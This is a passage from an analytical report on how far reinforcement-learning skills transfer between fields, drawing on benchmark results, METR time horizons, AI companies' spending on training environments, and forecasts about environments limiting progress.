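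Graders that take this much expert time are expensive to build in large numbers, so if transfer is narrow, models should do poorly here. Scores on other programming tests complicate that explanation. Cognition trained SWE-2 from the open model Kimi K3. The scores below come from the benchmark's release and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
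| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8 | 23.9 | 17.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9 | 27.3 | 21.5 |

SWE-2 scores little more than half as much on Terminal-Bench 4 as on FrontierCode 1.1, even though Terminal-Bench 4 gives precise instructions and is easier to grade because the checks are automatic. Evidently ease of grading does not determine the scores, and the difficulty of the tasks matters a great deal.

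Difficulty also confounds the comparison between the two versions of FrontierCode. In the newer version, reference solutions change 67% more files, and tasks have 43% more criteria that reduce the whole score to zero if a solution fails any of them. SWE-2 scored 26.1 points lower on the newer version, while Astra scored 10.5 points lower. Kimi K3 scored 26.5 points lower without Cognition's training, so SWE-2's drop doesn't necessarily show that it was trained too narrowly for the older version.

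### Task length across fields

Percentages on different benchmarks have no common scale. METR's solution is to use human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The underlying formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a typical β of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 35% of tasks that take a person 200 minutes.

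METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this method to nine benchmarks. Horizons in mathematics, science questions and software were 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving doubled only about every 20 months.

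It isn't safe to infer narrow transfer from the large differences in level, or broad transfer from the similar growth rates, though each seems to favour that conclusion. Computer use was behind even though a program can often grade it, and the creators of one of the benchmarks traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Similar growth rates could also mean that developers were training on each of these fields directly. METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The comparison left out most of the work of managers and nurses, for example.

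Equal growth in the length of tasks models can complete may not mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as those that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In early 2025, the time horizon for computer use was a few minutes at most. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, that horizon could have grown as fast as the one for mathematics for a while with a much smaller improvement in skill.

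METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

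These results are evidence against very strong transfer, since years of training on checkable work had not made the models good at either job. But the count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one that is good enough, so models can improve a lot before the count changes.

*hurtling through 2026* offers another rough way to compare fields, by setting its author's January 2026 forecasts of what AI would achieve that year against progress by August. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, playing and designing games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. No AI agent was close to organizing a typical wedding for 100 guests, which the author attributes to weak reliability and judgment. These results fit a mixture of general progress and extra progress where grading is easy, but they measure one person's surprise, and the author chose milestones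 that were easy to specify.

### Why the same scores fit both positions

A model's improvement in a field can have at least four sources:

total gain = better pretraining + practice in the field + transfer from other fields + better harness and more computation

Suppose two companies' models each improve by 20 points at contract review, and 5 of those points come from better pretraining. The first company gets the remaining 15 by building environments for contract review, and the second gets them by training on mathematics and code. Their published scores are identical, but the first company is more likely to need new environments for the next profession.

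Pretraining can improve a model in many fields at once without any transfer from reinforcement learning, so broad gains alone don't show that transfer occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in software, science, computer use and professional work, as broad transfer would predict. It credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not separate their effects. Companies have also bought training environments for many of these areas, so the gains may come from direct training.

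The harness can change a score by as much as a new generation of models might. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets the model keep notes as it plays. Discovering unfamiliar rules is a good test of the general skill that Zhang and colleagues expect varied environments to produce, but these two scores suggest very different levels of ability.

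### What developers could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be a model's scores just before and just after reinforcement learning, in the same harness and with the same amount of computation per task, which would remove the effect of pretraining. Because SWE-2's starting model is known, we can see that Cognition's training added between 4.5 and 6.2 points on each of the four programming benchmarks, including FrontierCode 2.0, which came out after the model. The gains therefore carried over fairly evenly within programming. However, these results don't measure gains in other fields, and Cognition makes both the model and FrontierCode, so the training and the benchmark may reflect the same idea of good code.

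Outsiders would also need to know which fields the training covered, how many environments and tasks each field had, and what share of computation each received. A list of benchmarks kept out of training is not enough, because a model can practise very similar tasks without seeing the benchmark. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about a page long, which leaves little room for these details.

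Even a full list would not separate the effects of training in different fields. To do that, a developer could leave one field, such as accounting, out of reinforcement learning and publish the model's accounting scores before and after. Training a second copy with accounting tasks included would show how much direct practice adds. Controlled studies of mathematics training already make such comparisons with small models. A frontier company could run one on a smaller version of its own model without revealing how it builds its environments.

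## What AI companies' spending on environments shows about transfer

AI companies do not publish their transfer ratios, but reporters and analysts have learned a fair amount about what the companies buy. These companies have run far more reinforcement learning than anyone else, so their purchases may reflect what they know about how well it carries over. Dwarkesh Patel and others take the purchases as a sign that transfer is weak, arguing that the companies would not keep paying for new tasks in so many kinds of work if skills carried over well. The strength of this argument depends on what the companies buy, what it costs them and whether they would buy less if transfer were strong.

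### From mathematics to simulated offices

Scale AI was one of the largest outside suppliers of training data in 2024, and sold mainly data that people had labelled or written. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put its revenue that year above $1.4 billion. After Meta took a large stake in Scale in 2025, several other AI companies mostly stopped buying from it, to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most.

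By then, demand was moving towards tasks for reinforcement learning. One of the people Barber and Denain consulted thought demand for mathematics tasks might already be shrinking. Code remained in high demand, but a coding environment might now contain a project tracker and an editor as well as the repository, so that the model has to work as an employed programmer would.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments by January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hired developers abroad to copy websites such as DoorDash. Others built replicas of Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, which a buyer can combine into a larger simulated workplace.

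Later in 2026, some sellers specialized further. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes Halluminate, which sells only finance environments and has four of the five leading closed-model developers in the United States as customers. In one task from its benchmark, an agent must revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions and leave other provisions alone. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on the benchmark's 88 tasks. Halluminate looks for weaknesses that it can sell environments to fix, so the score doesn't fairly represent what models can do in finance.

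OOAK, a Paris start-up, builds environments from real company records instead of replicas. It licenses emails, chats, documents and project files from companies with 50 to 500 employees. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) gives the example of an inventory order linked to records showing whether the goods reached the warehouse. The real outcome then serves as a check on the agent's work.

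The older data firms have responded to the same demand. Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

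The largest buyers differ in how they buy. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams buy their own environments, mostly for coding and computer use. Google also owns Sheets, Docs and Slides, so it has less need to pay for copies of office software.

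### What tasks and environments cost

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The Chinese prices, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, come from 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies.

| Product | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
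| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| One record of a user's behaviour (China) | About $150 to $440 |
| One complete record of a piece of work (China) | Up to about $1,500 |

The tasks can easily cost more than the environment that holds them. A $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks at $1,000 each costs $220,000 in total, and the copy accounts for 9% of that. The copy also lasts longer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT Agent and reuses them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

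Exclusive deals make total spending a poor measure of how much training material a company gets. Exclusive use of a task costs four to five times the ordinary price, so a task bought for $2,000 would otherwise cost $400 to $500. The extra money keeps the task from competitors but doesn't add to what the model learns.

### The billion-dollar report

The most widely quoted figure for a single buyer comes from the news outlet The Information. In September 2025, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cited its report that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, later turned this minimum into a maximum, describing a rumour that Anthropic might allocate up to $1 billion. It also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by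 2030, but those sums cover human experts as well as environments.

The venture capital firm Wing VC gives a far lower estimate in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026). It put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would bring the total to only $450 million.

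Both figures may be right, because Wing VC estimated contracts with outside sellers in two areas, while Anthropic's leaders may have been discussing every field and including the cost of building environments themselves. Jennifer Li, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that all the big AI companies build environments in-house. Wing VC has an interest in this market because it backed Bespoke Labs, which sells environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), but that would give it more reason to exaggerate spending than to understate it.

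The newest figures come from sellers and people close to them:

| Seller | Product | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OOAK | Environments made from real company records | Over $100 million |
| Fleet | Copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel | Over $60 million |
| Halluminate | Finance environments | Mid-eight figures |

Fleet's revenue was only $1 million a year in late 2025, according to The Information. If "mid-eight figures" means about $50 million, these three companies together take in roughly $210 million a year. There are dozens of other sellers, so total spending is plausibly at least several hundred million dollars a year.

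Annualized revenue can overstate a year's sales, however, because it multiplies revenue from a recent month or quarter. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, or about $1.2 billion at a yearly rate, but its June revenue alone annualized to $2 billion. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, also reports that about 91% of Mercor's first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Most of Mercor's business is expert work and evaluation, so its revenue doesn't measure spending on environments either.

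EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That total includes some environments, but here too nobody has given a separate figure for them.

### The cost of tasks beside the cost of compute

At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, about six times the number of agent tasks DeepSeek listed for its V3.2 model. Reinforcement learning on them would add compute costs, which Mechanize, a seller of programming environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task, according to Barber and Denain. The table applies that estimate at three prices.

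| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them | Tasks' share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion | 8% |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | 45% |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million | 89% |

A complex task probably needs more compute than a simple one, so the last row understates the cost of training. The first row is unrealistic because training on five million cheap tasks would take about three times as much money as Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that spending at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. A faulty $200 task can also waste $2,400 of compute, so a company with $1 billion to spend on tasks would do better to buy fewer and better ones.

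$1 billion is about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, but only about 5% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2026. Anthropic's compute spending has since grown quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including the cost of running models for customers. If research still accounted for about 60% of compute costs, as it did in 2025, Anthropic would be spending about $13 billion a year on research compute, and $1 billion would be about 7% of that. The research share may well have fallen, since sales to customers grew quickly.

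Data is a substantial expense for smaller companies. If the $500 million that Forbes reports is spread evenly, each of the six Chinese companies spends about $83 million a year with American data firms. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six. MiniMax and Z.ai may not be among the six, and their budgets have probably grown since then.

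### Whether strong transfer would stop the buying

The argument from spending assumes that a company would stop buying tasks in a field if training elsewhere already improved its model there. But direct training can pay even when transfer is good. A company gains from buying tasks if

value of a point × (gain from direct training − gain from transfer) > cost of tasks + cost of compute

Suppose 1,000 contract-review tasks cost $2,000 each and need $2,400 of compute each, for a total of $4.4 million. Training on them alone would raise the model's contract-review score by 20 points, each worth $1 million to the company. If training in other fields provides 4 of those points, the tasks add 16, worth $16 million. If it provides 12, the tasks add 8, worth $8 million. The company should buy the tasks in both cases, although three times as much carried over in the second. The tasks stop being worth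 buying only when transfer provides more than 15.6 of the 20 points, or 78%. If each point is worth $10 million, that threshold rises to about 98%.

These values are invented, but the largest companies can earn a lot from small improvements. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, so an improvement that raised it by a tenth of a percent would have brought in $11.6 million in three months. With that much to gain, a company could have reason to keep buying environments even if the transfer ratio were 0.5 or 0.8, so continued buying rules out only nearly complete transfer.

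Some knowledge also can't come from general training. Even a well-trained accountant has to learn a new company's software and conventions. OOAK's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, similarly argues that AI companies have taught models to reason and now need to teach them how real work gets done. Defenders of the spending argument can fairly answer that an accountant learns the new system in a few weeks, without thousands of graded attempts. That difference shows that models learn less efficiently, but it doesn't measure how much of their skill carries over.

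Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies want more variety in environments as well as more tasks in each field. Companies would buy widely whether they expected variety to produce transfer, as Amodei does, or expected no transfer and needed to cover each field they cared about. The difference should appear mainly later, because if variety produces general skill, each new field should eventually need fewer tasks than the last. Sales were still rising quickly in late 2026, but that might only mean that companies had not yet bought enough variety.

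AI companies also buy some environments to replace tasks their models have mastered, which they would need to do however well skills carry over. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments must double every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models.

The richest companies can also afford to buy environments as a hedge. A company that is unsure how far skills carry over can buy them for a few percent of what it spends on research compute, and it risks falling behind if it doesn't. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants sellers to compete until some kinds of environment become cheap, with the start-ups' investors bearing part of the cost. That may be part of why it buys from many sellers.

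Companies may also be copying one another. Four leading developers buy from the same finance specialist, but these may not be four independent judgments that finance needs its own training, because some of the developers may have bought in the expectation that the others would. Evidence from China makes pure imitation less likely. 硅星人Pro reports that model developers there have begun to calculate the return on data purchases and to run ablations, which compare training with and without the data. They have also blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor. But a finance dataset can pass such a test by improving finance scores alone, so even careful buyers may not have measured transfer. The article also mentions reports of companies buying questions to climb benchmark rankings, and transfer hardly matters for that purpose.

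Even after these replies, the spending is some evidence that training environments must keep multiplying. Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised improvements in making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional reinforcement learning, which suggests that general training had left much room for improvement in ordinary office software. However, most claims that every field needs its own environments come from people who sell environments. Wu told Fortune that simulating a banker's work is fundamentally different from simulating a programmer's. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that every job in the economy will need its own agents, in a post announcing that investors had put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Both may be right, but neither provides measurements of transfer.

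### Purchases that would distinguish strong from weak transfer

The mix of tasks a company buys is better evidence of whether it expects transfer than the amount it spends. Suppose a company wants a model to handle expense reports and has the money for 1,000 tasks. It could buy 1,000 versions of one workflow in one accounting program, with different names, dates and amounts, or 20 tasks from each of 50 kinds of office work, including expense reports. The second order makes sense only if the company expects training on the other 49 kinds to help with expense reports, or also wants the model to do that other work. If it expects little help from them, the first order makes more sense.

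Wing VC predicts that AI companies will buy many near-copies of the same training environment. It expects progress to come from "replication training", in which an agent repeats one workflow thousands of times in slightly varied environments. This is an investor's forecast rather than a record of orders. Companies might also buy near-copies to make a model more reliable, since a model that learned the basic skill elsewhere may still need practice to get 99% of a customer's expense reports right. Buying a full set of environments for one accounting program, and then another full set for a competing program that does the same job, would be better evidence of weak transfer.

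OpenAI's hundreds of website copies are consistent with both positions. Agents in CoinRun needed thousands of levels to play new ones well, so a model might need a few hundred sites to learn browsing in general. OpenAI might instead have copied the sites its customers use most, with the model learning each one separately. If browsing skill carries over, OpenAI should eventually be able to stop adding sites without its agent failing on new ones; otherwise, it will have to keep buying copies as popular sites change.

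AI companies have already shifted their buying away from mathematics environments. This is consistent with a founder's remark to Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well, and with experiments in which mathematics training barely changed scores on medical exams. But the founder sells environments and benefits if buyers prefer ones that are harder to make. Companies may also have bought fewer mathematics tasks for reasons unrelated to transfer, since they can produce such tasks cheaply themselves and their models may already have mastered most of them.

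Another of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a researcher at a newer AI company, wanted tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills. This suggests that at least some buyers count on transfer between related tasks. The growth of separate finance and office products suggests that they do not count on transfer between distant tasks.

The best evidence would be the size of an AI company's orders as it enters one field after another. If it bought 10,000 tasks for accounting, 4,000 for insurance and 1,000 for contract review, and the model reached the same standard in each, training in the earlier fields would probably have contributed much of the model's skill in the later ones. Three orders of 10,000 would point to weak transfer, provided the fields were about equally hard and valuable. Buyers and sellers have these numbers, but confidentiality agreements prevent at least one seller,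 OOAK, from even naming its customers.

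## When environment building would limit the pace of progress

AI companies want more training environments, but a shortage would limit progress only if models need more than people can build in time. How many a model needs depends on whether the gains from different environments add up, which the average transfer between two environments doesn't measure. If each environment adds a small but different gain in every other kind of work, a few dozen might be enough. If they all add the same small gain, even thousands would leave a model weak at whatever it had not practised.

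### Whether small transfers add up

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose that training in one environment gives an agent the full gain available there and a fraction t of the full gain in every other environment. For the 7-billion-parameter agents of Xi and colleagues, the average was about 0.08. If the gains add up, then after training in n environments the agent's gain in a new one is

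gain = n × t, up to a maximum of 1

At t = 0.08, training in 13 environments is enough for the full gain in an environment the agent has never seen, because 13 × 0.08 = 1.04.

But the gains may overlap. An agent that has learned to search efficiently in a quiz doesn't need to learn it again in a shop. Suppose each new environment adds only a fraction r of what the previous one added. Then

gain = t × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

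and the total can never exceed t / (1 − r), however many environments the developer builds. The table shows the gain in a new environment as a percentage of the full gain.

| Training environments | t = 0.08, gains add | t = 0.08, r = 0.8 | t = 0.20, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 27 | 39 |
| 13 | 100 | 38 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

In the last column, the transfer from one environment to another is two and a half times as large as in the first, yet the agent never gets past 40%. Halving t in the first column would only raise the number of environments needed from 13 to 25. Whether small transfers add up therefore matters more than the size of the transfer between any two environments. A developer with 1,000 kinds of work to cover would need 13 environments if the gains add. If the gains level off at 40%, getting the full gain everywhere would take all 1,000,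 though perhaps with fewer tasks in each.

The results of Xi and colleagues look more like overlap. Their agent's average held-out gain was 3.4 points after one environment and 3.8 after two, when simple addition would have given almost 7. Those figures would imply that r is about 0.12 and that the gain would level off below 4 points, but they are too noisy to take literally, and the second round of training may have erased some of what the first taught.

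Larger experiments do not show such an early ceiling. With r = 0.8, an agent would have 99% of its possible gain after 20 environments, but Dong and colleagues' agents were still improving between 500 and 1,978. One reason may be that t varies between pairs. In Hua and colleagues' negotiation study, training on one haggling game helped most with the other haggling game. A larger collection is more likely to contain an environment similar to the test task, so scores can rise even if dissimilar environments add nothing. Researchers could check this by removing the most similar environments from the training set and seeing whether the others still help.

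### When tasks run short and when compute does

Environments limit the pace of progress when they are so scarce that more of the other inputs, such as compute, adds little. This was true of the *RLVE* model that had stopped improving, which gained far more from new environments than from extra compute spent on its old problems.

Compute limits progress when a developer has more good tasks than it can afford to train on. How soon that happens depends on the compute used per task. Mechanize estimates $2,400 per task, but Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). A developer with $1 billion of compute could train on about 417,000 tasks at $2,400 each, or 10 million at $100 each. At the lower figure, it is much more likely to run out of tasks before compute.

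Pretraining avoided this problem because people had already written the text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize estimated how much material reinforcement learning would need if it used as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break, to work through them. A thousand times the compute, used in the same way, would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the total would be on the order of 10,000 years, similar to the human effort that went into the game GTA V.

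The cost would depend heavily on the length of the tasks. Six thousand years is about 50 million one-hour tasks or 1.3 million 40-hour tasks. At $2,000 per task, the one-hour tasks would cost about $100 billion and the 40-hour tasks $2.6 billion. The second figure is too low, because a week-long task costs more to write and check than an hour-long one, but the difference shows why developers want longer tasks.

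A shortage of tasks can also develop over time. Suppose a company has just enough good tasks to use all its compute, and then its compute triples every year while its supply of good tasks only doubles. After three years it has 27 times the compute and 8 times the tasks. If each task uses the same amount of compute as before, there are no new tasks for over two thirds of the compute.

Companies spend far less on environments than on compute, but environments can still limit progress if more money doesn't quickly produce more of them. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while expanding. Finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another founder said this difficulty kept their company from earning more.

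Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and cite the researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. The argument is that without varied, well-made tasks, much of any extra compute is wasted. Two results now challenge this view. Training on a few hundred office tasks improved a large model's programming, and language models can write environments for under a dollar each, which might soon end the shortage. The best reply to the second point is that checking is still scarce, since most of the cheap environments that Wang and colleagues inspected contained bugs.

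If language models learn to build and check good environments, developers can turn compute into environments, and compute becomes the main limit on progress. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of good environments, so a model would have to succeed at day-long tasks at least 80% of the time to build one mostly on its own. In September 2025, he thought models were about three years from that success rate.

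For some kinds of work, nobody can build a realistic environment at any price. Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in a 2026 essay for his podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, arguing that a training task must be repeatable as well as gradable. A thousand agents can each practise on an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase on its site. Developers can get around this by copying the site, but they can't copy a court case, an election or the first five years of a business, where the result arrives months or years later and nobody can rerun events to learn which decision mattered. For such work, a model has to rely on transfer from other tasks or learn on the job.

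### Automating AI research first

A company that mainly wants to speed up AI research needs environments for programming, running experiments and making training more efficient, but not for most other work, such as accounting or law. Weak transfer between professions therefore need not slow it down. Its own staff are experts in the subject, and some of the tasks are easy to grade. Barber and Denain mention one based on "speedrunning", in which the aim is to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Grading it requires only a timer and a test of the finished model.

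Greenblatt defended a similar view in an August interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He argued that AI research is especially suited to automation because so much of it is verifiable. He thought AI systems might fully automate it by 2030 or 2031, after which four or five years' worth of progress might happen in one year.

Automated research might even solve the problem of weak transfer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told Patel that he expects current models' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. Companies would then never have to build environments for most professions.

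The main reply is that research also involves choosing problems and judging results, which are much harder to grade than code. A good choice of problem may not produce results for months, and a disappointing result may mean that the idea was wrong or was badly tested. If skills carry over weakly, programming practice will not teach this judgment. This fits METR's finding that models could not design useful tests of AI. Barnett and colleagues, who expect a great deal from training on software, also doubt that skilled coding models would necessarily be good at high-level management or at planning outside software.

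A standard formula for partial automation shows how much this could matter. If AI makes a share s of research work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If 80% of researchers' time goes to gradable work and AI does that work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the gradable work took no time at all, research would be only five times as fast. At that point, more programming environments would add very little, and the supply of environments that teach judgment would limit the pace of research.

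Compute could also limit training in judgment. Suppose a model proposes experiments, and the only way to score a proposal is to run the experiment, which costs $100,000. Scoring eight different proposals for one task would cost $800,000, and doing this for 1,000 tasks would cost $800 million. A company could save money by using experiments it has already run and asking the model to predict which of several methods worked best. This would train the model to judge proposals, but not necessarily to come up with good ones.

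In his introduction to the *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, Patel wrote that he had expected both compute and data from human experts to limit any such acceleration, because he thinks expert data underlies most of today's progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, a response on the forum LessWrong, summarizes Patel's view as the claim that AI learns a skill only if it has plenty of gradable examples of that skill, although it can combine skills to some extent. The response rejects that claim even for current models. Surge AI's model, trained on office tasks, also improved at programming, which is evidence against the strict version of the claim. It is weaker evidence about research judgment, which is less like anything in the model's training.

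Forecasters still disagree widely about the chance that AI systems, with fixed amounts of compute and outside data, would improve AI research enough to start a long feedback loop. Erdil put it at 10% to 20% over the next three years and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

Even if automated research needs few environments, a company that sells AI for other jobs may need many. Mechanize was founded on a bet that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center".

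### A sudden jump or a steady trend

Barnett and colleagues take the unusual view that transfer is weak now but will become strong. In June 2025 they argued that reinforcement learning was where language models had been before GPT-3, when developers usually trained a model further for each task. Reinforcement learning still produced skills that quickly broke down outside the training settings. GPT-3 could handle many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, and they predicted that training in thousands of varied environments would likewise produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

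To supply the tasks, they proposed "replication training", a name that Wing VC uses for something else. A model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. Grading is simple because the original program is available for comparison, and there is plenty of software to copy. They expect such tasks to teach a model to follow instructions exactly, notice its own mistakes and keep working for the equivalent of months. They admit that thorough tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly.

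Barnett and colleagues need to explain why developers who have already trained models in thousands of environments still report narrow skills. They can fairly answer that the published efforts are too small to test their prediction. Even if each of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek lists for V3.2 took a person 40 hours, the total would be under 400 years, far short of 10,000. It is harder for them to explain how copying software would teach a model to handle work that has no original to copy, since even a million replication tasks might all exercise similar skills.

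In a 2025 post, Greenblatt responded to a related prediction that AI would improve unusually fast once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. He agreed that better environments would drive much of the progress over the next year or two. But he thought they had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so the existing trend included their effect. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them, and the trend would slow without new ones. Companies that put more effort into environments also put less into other work that was nearly as useful.

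His argument is compatible with environments limiting progress, because an input can remain the limit year after year while its supply grows steadily. He would have to explain why mathematics moved well ahead of the forecasts in *hurtling through 2026*, but his claim was mainly about software, and he had allowed for a faster advance in mathematics. He guessed that OpenAI had found a better way to verify proofs, which would matter much less outside mathematics.

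Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was in talks to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The proposed price suggests that skill at building environments is scarce, though part of it may have been for the staff. In November, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which fits the essay's doubt that replication training would be enough to achieve it. He also predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store. Beating games it had not trained on would be good evidence for the broad skill he and his co-authors expected.

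### Learning from less practice

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the basic problem is how models learn. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel agreed that another student who did very well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career.

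Sutskever also suspects that developers choose environments with benchmarks in mind, perhaps without intending to. Together with weak generalization, this would explain why models do well on tests but make simple mistakes in use, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. Building more environments of the same kind would then raise scores without helping much with real work.

Sutskever points to people as evidence that better learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, perhaps because evolution has supplied good vision. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from far less practice than models need. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning. He thinks progress is limited by a shortage of ideas rather than by environments or compute, since companies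 already have enough compute to test new methods.

He would have to explain the results of 2026, when AI solved famous open problems in mathematics and forecasting bots matched professionals. Mathematics fits his comparison fairly well, since the models resemble a student who has practised it for 10,000 hours. Forecasting is harder to explain this way, unless the models practised it as heavily. Neither result shows that models learn as efficiently as people, because a company can make up for inefficient learning with huge amounts of practice.

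A model that learned efficiently from its own work would need fewer environments. Patel's essay describes one possible method, on-policy self-distillation. After a week on a job, a model has a long record of what it did and found out. Training adjusts its weights so that it makes the same predictions without the record as it did with it. This step needs no grader, though Patel imagines that a user would first approve the week's work. In a more speculative version, the model would also build simulations of what it encountered on the job and practise in them. Developers would still need environments, but building them would mainly take compute.

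SSI may be working on something similar. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported an investor saying that the company would launch its first model within days. Outside experts believed the model could update its weights as it read, but Sutskever had said nothing about it. Patel still sees a role for reinforcement learning in environments before a model starts work, because a model has to be fairly competent before anyone will give it a real job to learn from.
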